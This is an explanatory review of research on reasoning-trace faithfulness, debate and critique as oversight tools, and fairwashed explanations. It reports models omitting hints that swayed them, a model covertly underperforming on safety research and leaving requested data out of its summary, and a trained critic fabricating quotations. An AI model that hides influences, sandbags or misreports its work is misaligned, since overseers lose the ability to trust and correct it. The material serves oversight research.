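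*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to models that write long reasoning traces. Young reports that when hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used the hints more but mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

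Young then tested 12 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. Five were text hints that gave a Stanford professor's opinion, the model's own supposed earlier answer, an answer key in the question's metadata, the answer an automatic grader expected, or an answer taken from a database without permission. The sixth moved the target option to the top of the list. The text hints produced 10,276 switches, and the traces mentioned the hint in 69.7 percent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was not clearly higher for bigger models.

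Models mentioned the hint 79 percent of the time when it was a stolen answer, 54 percent when it came from a professor, and only 36 percent when it was their own supposed earlier answer. An overseer who worries about flattery or stubbornness would therefore learn less from these traces than one who worries about cheating.

The lowest of these rates, 36 percent, may be too low. Young asked each question only once without a hint, so some of the switches may have happened by chance. Moving the target option to the top of the list was followed by 186 switches in 5,976 attempts. If those all happened by chance, chance could also account for 186 of the 650 switches that followed the reminder of an earlier answer. A trace can't be expected to mention a hint that had no effect, and without those 186 cases the rate would be about 50 percent.

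Overseers may also not see the text that mentions the hint. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning traces but in only 28.6 percent of the final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 percent of its traces and in none of its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) counted 10,506 switches. The hint appeared in the trace but not the answer in 55.4 percent of them, and in neither in 11.8 percent. The prompt asked the models to select one option, so a brief final answer would leave out most of the reasoning anyway, though Young describes the gap as suppression. Whatever the cause, an overseer who reads only the answer can miss the hint. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of the trace, and a summary can omit the mention of the hint.

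### Cues that reach an agent through its tools

An agent that reads someone's email may pick up that person's opinions even if nobody states them in the prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning traces record this kind of influence. They gave 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6, questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each question came with a cue to the user's preference, either in the user's message or in a tool result. The cue was either a plain summary ("explicit") or raw material such as emails or browsing history ("implicit").

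To meet their standard, a trace had to state a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, not just mention the cue. All 15 models met it less often when the cue came through a tool than when the same words appeared in the user's message, and less often for implicit cues than for explicit ones. The gap between user messages and tool results was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 points for OLMo 3.1-32B.

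A low rate matters less if the model seldom follows such cues. Gema and colleagues therefore also calculated how often a model adopts a preference without recording the decision:

U = A × (1 − V)

A is the share of all answers that follow the cue, and V is the share of those answers whose trace states the decision. If V is 0.2, a model that follows 60 percent of cues does so without stating the decision in 48 percent of all cases, compared with 8 percent for a model that follows 10 percent of cues. OLMo was close to the 10 percent example for cues that came through tools. Across the 15 models, U was 3 to 21 points higher for tool results than for user messages.

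These figures may include some answers that the cue did not influence, because each cue pointed to one of two sides and 43 to 58 percent of answers took that side, depending on the type of cue. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases in which the same model took no firm position without the cue.

The traces did little to help another AI model, GPT-5.6-Luna, detect tailored answers. With only the conversation and the final answer, its AUC was about 0.7. Adding the trace raised this by only 0.01 to 0.02 for cues in the user's message and made no detectable difference for cues from tools. Telling the models that a monitor would review their reasoning did not reliably help either. An instruction to name every source narrowed the gap between cues from tools and cues in the user's message in seven models, but in four of them this was mostly because the traces recorded less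 about cues in the user's message.

Agents can also leave out of their reports how well they did the work. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when coding tasks looked like safety research and 16 percent when matched tasks looked like capabilities research. According to excerpts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, most of the sessions that first raised suspicion contained no obvious decision to do less. In *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, the Chinese news site IT之家 described a case in which the model omitted data that a researcher had asked for and chose not to mention this in its summary.

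### What the hint test measures

Scores on the hint test depend heavily on the method used to judge whether an explanation mentions the hint. Young scored the same switches in two ways. A keyword search, with unclear cases sent to a panel of three AI judges, gave an overall rate of 82.6 percent. Having Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the trace depended on the hint gave 69.7 percent. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the two rates were 97 and 54 percent. A trace that mentions the professor but argues for the answer on other grounds passes a keyword search but may fail the stricter test.

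*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, a companion paper by Young (2026), shows that the choice of method can reverse rankings. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 models under one method and seventh under the other. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 percent in Young's experiment and 39 percent in the one by Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the higher score to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of a mention, so it is not evidence that traces have become more faithful since 2025.

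Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to the hint test in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They argue that any explanation in words compresses a very large computation and has to leave things out, so a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. They ran the test on three small models, and it labelled at least 80 percent of the traces unfaithful. They then examined those traces in other ways.

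Researchers replaced each reasoning trace with an ellipsis to see whether the model's answer changed. In many settings, the answer changed for more than 20 percent of the traces, which means that those traces had contributed to it. The researchers also made the models unlearn single reasoning steps. For one model, at least half of the testable traces contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned. This standard is lenient, since one such step is enough for the whole trace to pass.

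Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the hint:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of sampled traces that ended in the hinted answer, c is how many of them mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n. With 16 traces, one model reached nearly 90 percent when the hint was the professor's opinion, while the other two stayed below 50 percent. The paper concludes that much of the apparent unfaithfulness comes from a limited budget for explanation. But the measure rises quickly with the number of traces, even if mentions are rare. If only 10 of 100 traces mention the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 84 percent. An overseer normally reads one trace, so her chance of seeing the hint mentioned would be 10 percent.

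Their best evidence comes from swapping traces. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the hinted option. The "old" trace is the one it wrote without the hint, and the "new" trace is the one it wrote with the hint but without mentioning it. The influence of the hint then has two parts, each averaged over the questions:

direct effect = p(hint, old trace) − p(no hint, old trace)

indirect effect = p(no hint, new trace) − p(no hint, old trace)

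Suppose p is 10 percent with the old trace and no hint. If adding the hint raises it to 30 percent, the direct effect is 20 points. If the new trace raises it to 35 percent with no hint in sight, the indirect effect is 25 points. For the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero in all three small models on every set of questions. So the traces were not merely justifications added to a decision that the hint had already settled. (The AI judge that looked for mentions in this study was poor, with a precision of 36 percent and a recall of 31 percent. The results from the ellipsis and the unlearning held up when Zaman and Srivastava kept only traces without any of the hint's words.)

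This shows that a trace can help produce an answer while leaving out the hint that shaped the trace. Whether to call the trace faithful depends on what the reader wants to know. The result is reassuring to a researcher asking whether the written steps helped produce the answer, but not to an overseer asking whether the model would have given the same answer without the professor's opinion, because the trace's arguments seem to come from the question alone. The overseer's trust in the next answer depends mostly on the second question, so the omission is a serious fault for oversight, whatever its cause.

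A high score on the hint test is also limited evidence. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out that a trace may mention the hint even though its other steps play no part in the answer, or may mention it but omit other important influences. The test covers only the influence the researchers planted. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) describes a broader method that finds which concepts in a question affect the answer most and checks whether the explanation names them.

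If the different tests all measured one underlying quality, a model that improved on one should improve on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* by training three small models to do better on one measure of faithfulness at a time, then scoring them on the rest. Four of the measures test how damaging or rewriting the trace affects the answer. Training on one of these four improved another of them in 96 of 144 comparisons, where chance would give about 72. Some measures conflicted. Training models to respond to an inserted mistake made them less stable under harmless paraphrasing in 8 of 12 cases.

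Training on the unlearning measure improved the other measures more consistently, in 47 of 55 comparisons. Sun and colleagues left out the hint test because its results depend on how researchers identify a mention. They also concede that there is no gold standard, since nobody has an independent record of a model's reasoning to compare with a trace. A faithfulness score from one test can therefore show that a model hides a certain kind of influence, but not that its explanations are faithful in general.

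### What readers notice

Reading an explanation closely is a poor way to find out whether it is faithful, because people can't observe the computation that the text is supposed to describe. *Investigating the Interplay* omits human ratings for this reason. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) found that an automatic detector that tracked a model's internal signals as it reasoned was generally more accurate than methods that judged only the visible reasoning.

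*Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond to deliberately false explanations. The study asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing headlines with help from an AI. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggested headlines in 11 styles, some with an explanation the model gave in the ordinary way and some with one it was told to make up. Participants rated each response on a five-point scale and later ranked groups of responses by trustworthiness.

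When people rated responses one at a time, trust did not differ significantly between any of the styles (p = 0.60). When they compared responses side by side, they ranked those with false explanations significantly lower than those with ordinary explanations. Most overseers see one answer with one explanation, so the individual ratings are closer to their situation.

The ratings averaged close to 4 out of 5 for every style, which left little room for differences to appear. Participants also had nothing at stake, and there is no right answer to which headline is best. Sharma and colleagues assumed without checking that the ordinary explanations reflected the models' real reasoning, so the experiment may have compared obviously invented explanations with subtly unfaithful ones. Participants could not see how the model had chosen a headline in either case. They probably ranked the false explanations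 lower because those explanations made less sense, so a false explanation that made perfect sense might have ranked as high as a true one.

### Faithful errors and unfaithful proofs

Faithful explanations can lead people to accept wrong answers. Every hint in Young's experiment pointed to an option the answer key marked wrong. The traces mentioned the text hints in about 70 percent of the switches, so thousands of traces counted as faithful while supporting a wrong answer. A hint attributed to a Stanford professor might also sway a human reader, although the experiment had no human readers. The danger is greatest when the overseer shares the model's mistake. If a model cites and applies an outdated dosage rule, a doctor who learned the same rule will approve of both the reasoning and the wrong dose.

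Even when the model follows an outdated rule, a faithful explanation helps the doctor find its errors. Once she learns that the rule has changed, she knows which of the model's earlier answers to doubt and which kinds of case to watch for. If the model had followed the old rule but cited the patient's blood tests, she would have no reason to connect its errors with the change.

An unfaithful explanation can still prove that an answer is right. Suppose a model has memorised that 8,051 is not a prime number, and then justifies its answer by writing that 83 × 97 = 8,051. The model didn't use the factors to reach its answer, but the overseer can multiply them and be certain that the answer is right. Her certainty covers only this number. If the model next declares that 8,053 is prime, she has no factors to multiply, and she can't learn from the earlier proof how the model reached its new answer.

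## Explanations that argue for and against an answer

A two-sided explanation, which some researchers call dual or contrastive, gives arguments both for and against an answer. It is meant to help overseers check for errors they couldn't find on their own. When an explanation argues only for an answer, readers have to think of the objections themselves. For example, an explanation of a chemistry answer may apply a gas formula correctly in every line but never mention that the formula is accurate only at low pressure. An overseer who doesn't know this will find nothing wrong. If the explanation must also argue against the answer, it may point out that the gas is at 200 atmospheres, and the overseer can then look up the formula's range in a minute.

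This works only if objections to wrong answers are more convincing, once checked, than objections to right ones. Suppose an AI is right 70 percent of the time, and an overseer who checks the objections finds them convincing for 60 percent of the wrong answers and 10 percent of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 180 wrong ones and 70 right ones face a convincing objection, so an answer that faces one has only a 28 percent chance of being right. The other answers have an 84 percent chance. If she can't check the objections and finds them equally convincing in both cases, they may make her less lenient toward every answer, but they won't help her tell right answers from wrong ones.

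### Exam problems that people could rarely solve

Palod and colleagues compared two-sided explanations with the kinds that language models usually provide. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave each eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but could rarely solve the problems. For each problem, they judged whether an answer from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 was correct, earning 25 cents for each correct judgement on top of a $3 fee. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

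Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw R1's full reasoning traces, and a third saw summaries of the traces. The fourth group read one-sided explanations of up to 250 words, which a different model had written after the answers were given. The fifth read two-sided explanations, with up to 250 words for the answer and up to 250 against it. The table gives the acceptance rates that Palod and colleagues report, and the sensitivity (d′) and leniency (c) calculated from those rates.

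| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who read traces accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones improved about as much as that of people who read two-sided explanations, and both groups judged 60.4 percent of the answers correctly. The groups differed mainly in that readers of traces became more willing to accept answers, while readers of two-sided explanations stayed about as willing as people who had no explanation.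 These acceptance rates don't support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell the difference.

The paper also describes the two-sided explanation as the only one that led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones. But in the paper's own figures, the summaries did both too, with smaller effects.

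Palod and colleagues also measure "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3 percent, in the group that had no explanation, followed by 43.9 percent with one-sided explanations, 43.6 with summaries, 41.9 with traces and 40.9 with two-sided explanations. They nevertheless state that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust over the group without explanations. They attribute that group's high figure to participants' limited knowledge, but participants in the other groups had limited knowledge too.

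All these differences are uncertain. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the 7-point drop in wrong answers accepted with two-sided explanations is roughly one standard error. The gains in d′ over no explanation are at most 1.7 standard errors. The clearest effect is that traces and one-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 14 or 15 points, a little over two standard errors. These calculations understate the uncertainty, because they treat each person's eight judgements as independent.

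The experiment also can't show that the objections themselves helped. The two-sided explanations could be twice as long as the one-sided ones, and no group read the case against an answer on its own. The traces also weren't purely one-sided. In the example the paper prints, R1 applies a rule about integrals, checks whether the rule is always valid, and derives it again before going on. Checks like this may partly explain why traces helped as much as two-sided explanations did.

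If we take the figures at face value, the choice between a trace and a two-sided explanation depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. With an AI that is right half the time, the two-sided explanation is better whenever accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. But suppose the AI is right 90 percent of the time and people accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. In 100 answers, switching from traces to two-sided explanations would then lead people to reject 6.6 more right answers and accept only 0.7 fewer wrong ones. The switch would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

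Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem. When they said they couldn't solve it, they judged 57 percent of the answers correctly with two-sided explanations, 59 percent with traces and 47 percent with no explanation. When they thought they could solve it given time, they were most accurate with two-sided explanations, at 64 percent. When they said they knew the answer immediately, they were most accurate with no explanation (80 percent) and least accurate with a two-sided one (62 percent). Some of them may have abandoned a correct judgement after reading an unnecessary objection, but the 62 percent seems to come from only 13 judgements.

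The explanations that people found most helpful did not lead to the best accuracy. Participants said that 83 percent of the one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 72 percent of the two-sided ones, 64 percent of the summaries and 57 percent of the traces. Traces came last even though they tied for the best accuracy and were the only one of the four types that had any part in producing the answers.

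When people called a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87 percent of the time and judged it correctly 56 percent of the time. When they called a trace unhelpful, they accepted 36 percent of the answers and judged 67 percent correctly. With two-sided explanations, people were instead more accurate when they found the explanation helpful (64 percent) than when they didn't (51 percent). Participants rated helpfulness after deciding whether to accept the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

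### True and false claims

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found a similar trade-off in an earlier experiment with a different task. In it, 80 people each judged whether 20 claims were true or false. The claims came from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write statements that will fool other players. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, received ten Wikipedia passages about each claim, said whether the claim was true, and explained why. It judged 78 percent of the claims correctly. For the contrastive explanations, the researchers asked it to explain both why the claim was true and why it was false, and showed participants the two arguments side by side.

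| Shown with the claim | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Contrastive explanation | 73% | 56% | 0.76 | −0.23 |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 | −0.65 |

In the last two columns, a judgement counts as acceptance if it matched ChatGPT's verdict, even in the groups that never saw the verdict.

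Contrastive explanations raised accuracy from 35 to 56 percent when the one-sided explanation was wrong, and lowered it from 87 to 73 percent when the one-sided explanation was right. Sensitivity was almost the same with both kinds, and nearly all of the difference was in leniency. That would be expected if contrastive explanations worked mainly by leaving out ChatGPT's verdict, which the one-sided explanations included. But with only 16 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in sensitivity.

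If these effects stayed the same size, contrastive explanations would lead to more correct judgements than one-sided ones only if the AI were right less than 60 percent of the time. ChatGPT was right 78 percent of the time, and people who read contrastive explanations were right about 69 percent of the time overall, compared with 74 percent for those who read one-sided explanations.

People judged claims slightly more accurately with the Wikipedia passages than with contrastive explanations when ChatGPT was right, and about equally accurately when it was wrong. Reading the passages took 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with one minute for a one-sided explanation. Si and colleagues therefore recommend the passages to anyone who cares more about accuracy than time. Adding a one-sided explanation to the passages did not significantly improve accuracy. When the explanation was wrong, people were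 less accurate with both than with the passages alone (43 compared with 54 percent).

Participants also wrote down how they had decided. With contrastive explanations, 42 percent of the reasons they gave compared the strength of the two arguments. In another 27 percent, both arguments supported the same verdict, and participants adopted it. ChatGPT sometimes called a claim true even though the researchers had asked it to explain why the claim was false. Other arguments included evidence against their own conclusion, such as one that gave Neptune's 14 moons as a reason to reject the true claim that Neptune has more than 13.

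These failures helped people because they showed which side was hard to defend. A more capable model would probably fail less often, and readers would lose that clue. But it would also argue better for the correct answer, so its better arguments could help or hurt readers' judgment.

### Two AIs and a judge

Researchers have tested the effect of better arguments in experiments on debate, in which two AIs defend opposing answers before a less capable judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They assumed that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. A two-sided explanation resembles a single-round debate in which one model writes both arguments.

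*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked each quotation that really appeared in it. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time with debate, 78 percent with consultancy and 60 percent with no help. Both formats had the same 900-word limit, so judges weren't more accurate with debate because they had more to read.

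Making the AIs more persuasive improved AI judges' accuracy in debates, because it helped debaters with the right answer more than those with the wrong one. It reduced their accuracy in consultancies, because it helped consultants with the wrong answer more. The researchers made the AIs more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that a model rated most persuasive.

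Khan and colleagues also caution that the results depend on the verified quotations. Without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer was true, and the judge could not find out. When human judges got a debate wrong, it was usually because the debater with the right answer argued weakly, often with poorly chosen quotations.

Two later experiments tested debate on factual claims. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. Debates between two copies of GPT-4o raised accuracy from 63 to 70 percent, while consultancy left it about the same, at 60 percent. Judges who began with the right answer kept it only 49 percent of the time when a consultant argued for the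 wrong one.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known topics in science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides of the debates. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41 to 58 percent, while with consultancy it went from 51 to 49. The debate group happened to start well below chance, which makes the contrast look sharper than it is. The groups had roughly 90 and 80 people, so the 9-point gap between their final scores is only a little over one standard error.

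Combining the judges' answers improved accuracy somewhat. A majority vote among people who had read the same debate was right 63 percent of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence was right 65 percent of the time. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy.

However, consultancy is an unfairly weak baseline in these experiments. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that an overseer deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. But the experimenters made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, and most AI systems in use are right more than half the time.

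The figures that Rahman and colleagues report make it possible to estimate how much this matters. Judges ended up agreeing with the consultant 84 percent of the time when it was right and 63 percent when it was wrong, so they were correct in 37 percent of the latter cases. If a consultant is right with probability r, judges should match the 70 percent accuracy of debate when

0.84r + 0.37(1 − r) = 0.70

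which gives r ≈ 0.70. With an adviser that is right more than about 70 percent of the time, people would have done better with one-sided advice than with debate. The estimate is rough because the questions an AI gets wrong by itself tend to be harder than questions on which an experimenter assigns it the wrong side.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this more directly, with AI judges in place of people. In one comparison, the consultant defended the answer the model would have chosen, which was right for 71 to 88 percent of the questions, depending on the type of task. In the matching debates, one debater defended that answer and the other opposed it. Judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. In the debates, they caught far more of the wrong answers but rejected slightly more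 of the right ones. Overall accuracy was no higher with debate because right answers were much more common.

The same study compared debate with having the judge answer alone. Debate worked better when the debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge, except with the weakest judge. Giving the judge the text worked better still, which fits the finding that Wikipedia passages were at least as useful as arguments based on them. On maths, logic and science questions, where nothing was hidden, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone.

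### Critics that are free to agree

A model told to argue against an answer will do so even if it can find nothing wrong. The objection alone is therefore no evidence that the answer is wrong, and the overseer has to judge the quality of the objection. If the model could also agree with the answer, an objection could be evidence in itself. For example, if a critic objected to 60 percent of wrong answers and 10 percent of right ones, its objection would be useful evidence of an error even before the overseer read its reasons.

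Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested critics of this kind. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker AI judge decided whether it was correct. They compared this judge with one that heard only the first model defend its solution.

In three of five model pairings, adding the critic reduced the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions it rejected stayed about the same. This is a gain in sensitivity, whereas the experiments on people with assigned objections mostly found changes in leniency. Additional argument alone does not explain the gain, because on the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second solver that defended its own solution did not help the judge as much.

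The critic made no difference in the other two pairings because it was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. Judges in these pairings also checked less for themselves when they had a critic. When the small model gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had worked through the problem itself 67 to 82 percent of the time without a critic, but only 16 to 31 percent with one. In the successful pairings, judges treated the critic's objection as a claim to test.

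Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and letting the two sides reply to each other changed almost nothing. If this holds for people too, an overseer needs only one independent critique, which takes much less work to produce and read than a full debate. It may not hold, because people and AI judges respond differently to debate. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85 to 90 percent but didn't improve most other AI judges. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that drop could be due to chance.

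### Two convincing cases

Two-sided explanations are of little use when both arguments are convincing. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, one claim held that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history with 2,326 wins, when he actually ranks fifth. ChatGPT gave the correct rank when arguing against the claim, but when arguing for it, said just as confidently that he was third. It cited Wikipedia both times. The Wikipedia passage itself would have settled the question, but readers who saw only the two arguments and didn't know the answer had to guess which was wrong, and some guessed incorrectly.

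Equally strong arguments for and against an answer should leave the overseer's belief in it unchanged, but seeing them in side-by-side columns may lead her to think the answer is as likely to be wrong as right. If the AI is right 78 percent of the time, an overseer who accepts its answer whenever the arguments look balanced will be right 78 percent of the time, while one who flips a coin will be right half the time.

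An AI that writes both cases may also favor its own opinion. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe. If the same holds when one model writes both cases, a model that believes a wrong answer will tend to write a better case for it than against it. An overseer would then see the weakest objections when she most needs strong ones. Using a different model to write the objections might avoid this, if that model doesn't make the same mistake.

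### Objections to right answers

A critic assigned to argue against an answer has to object even when the answer is right. Palod and colleagues give a two-sided explanation of an integral that the AI had solved correctly. The case against the answer lists mistakes that the AI could have made but didn't, such as getting −1 for an intermediate result that should be 1. A careful reader might notice that the objections are hypothetical and trust the answer more, but a reader who can't follow the calculation sees a paragraph of reasons why the answer may be wrong.

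Critics can also learn to invent errors. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to solve maths problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker AI as judge. The solver got more reward when the judge accepted its solution, and the critic when the judge rejected it. Overall, the critic helped the judge, which stayed about as good at recognising correct answers throughout training, while a judge without a critic got steadily worse.

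However, the critic became less honest during training. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early on it often did. By the end it rarely did, and it objected to trivial ambiguities in the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge by limiting how much it could reason, the critic made up quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims. Letting the solver reply made the judge focus on the mathematics again, so allowing a reply seems to matter more when critics make false claims. In early trials with no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time.

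A limit of 150 words or fewer prevented this, but it also left less room to explain a subtle error. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident, so long objections may be risky with human overseers too.

False objections become a bigger problem as AI systems improve, because there are more right answers to object to. Suppose the AI is now right 95 percent of the time, and the overseer from the start of this section still finds the objection convincing for 60 percent of wrong answers and 10 percent of right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, she will find convincing objections to 30 wrong ones and 95 right ones. An answer with a convincing objection is still 76 percent likely to be right, so she should reject it only if accepting a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

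## Explanations made to mislead

Someone who controls an AI's explanations can make a useful cue worthless. In the earlier example, a checkable citation justified raising an overseer's confidence that an answer was right from 70 to 82 percent. Suppose a dishonest seller attaches citations to wrong answers as often as to right ones. Only 70 percent of the answers with citations are now right, but an overseer who doesn't know about the change will still raise her confidence to 82 percent.

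In the experiments below, researchers misled people on purpose. Some gave a false account of how a whole system works, and others argued for individual false answers. Training can have a similar effect without anyone intending it.

### Matching a model's decisions

A manager who has to approve a complex model usually can't read the model itself. She may instead get a short list of rules that imitates it. Developers commonly judge such rules by their fidelity, which is the share of cases in which the rules and the model reach the same decision:

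fidelity = 1 − (cases in which they disagree / all cases)

An explanation with high fidelity may be unfaithful, because fidelity measures only whether the explanation's rules match the model's decisions, not whether they give the model's reasons.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that an explanation can match every decision a model makes and still hide the model's use of a forbidden feature. Their proof uses two features that always have the same value, one permitted and one forbidden. The model uses the forbidden feature, but the explanation lists the permitted one and still predicts every decision correctly.

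Suppose a bank's model refuses every immigrant and accepts everyone else. The bank tells its loan officers that the model refuses people with less than five years of credit history in the country. If that description fits every immigrant who applies and no other applicant, the explanation predicts every decision correctly. A loan officer who considers credit history a fair criterion will approve the model, even though it uses immigration status instead.

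Real features rarely line up so neatly, but they don't have to. Here are 1,000 invented applicants:

| | Short credit history | Long credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrants (the model refuses all) | 190 | 10 |
| Other applicants (the model accepts all) | 10 | 790 |

The bank's explanation is wrong about only 20 people: the 10 immigrants with long credit histories and the 10 other applicants with short ones. Only these cases show that the explanation is false, and they lower its fidelity only to 98 percent. Refusal rates are not much more informative. The model refuses 100 percent of immigrants, but a model that really went by credit history would refuse 95 percent of them.

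Lakkaraju and Bastani also worked out how closely an acceptable explanation can match an unacceptable model. An acceptable explanation includes the features that users want and leaves out those they forbid. The share of cases in which it disagrees with the model is at most

a + 2r + s

where a is the disagreement of the best explanation of any kind, r is how often the best acceptable model departs from the real one, and s is the extra disagreement that comes from explaining that acceptable model in acceptable terms. If these are 1, 2 and 0.5 percent, there is an acceptable explanation that matches at least 94.5 percent of the decisions. The value of r is small whenever the permitted features together give away the forbidden one.

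Researchers call this practice fairwashing when it makes an unfair model look fair. *Fairwashing* (2019) showed that a program can produce many simple models that closely match an unfair one but look fairer, without access to the unfair model's inner workings. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) reports that such an explanation can also fit later decisions it was not built to explain. An overseer who tests the bank's explanation on next month's applicants may therefore find that it still fits. Aïvodji and colleagues suggest measuring how much unfairness varies among all the explanations that match a model well. If it varies widely, one fair-looking explanation is poor evidence that the model is fair, because an unfair-looking one would fit the decisions about as well.

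### A biased bail model

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested misleading explanations on law students. They first asked 47 students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use to predict whether that person would flee or reoffend if released on bail. Most of all, the students wanted it to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates and to leave out race and gender. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but ignored jail terms and missed court dates. The model was a readable list of rules, so they could show some students how it really worked.

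In the main experiment, 41 of the students saw either the real rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| Shown to the students | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Decisions matched | Would deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
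| Explanation 2 | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

In the study's best-known result, a misleading explanation (Explanation 3) made students 9.8 times as likely to trust the model as students who saw the real rules. This figure doesn't measure the gain over having no explanation, because every student saw either the rules or an explanation.

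The ratio could also change a lot with a single answer. With 41 students in four groups, 9.1 percent must be one student out of 11, and if one more in that group had said yes, the ratio would have been about 5. The difference of nearly 80 percentage points is more reliable, because chance would very rarely produce such a large gap even in groups of about ten. The smaller gap between Explanations 1 and 3 could easily be due to chance.

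The students based their trust mainly on whether an explanation mentioned race or gender, not on its fidelity, as they confirmed when the researchers asked for their reasons. Explanation 2 matched the model's decisions slightly better than the other two, yet hardly anyone who read it would have deployed the model. The students may have looked harder for race and gender than most overseers would, because they had recently been asked which facts a model should leave out. They were also warned that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but most of those whose explanation didn't mention race or gender still trusted the model.

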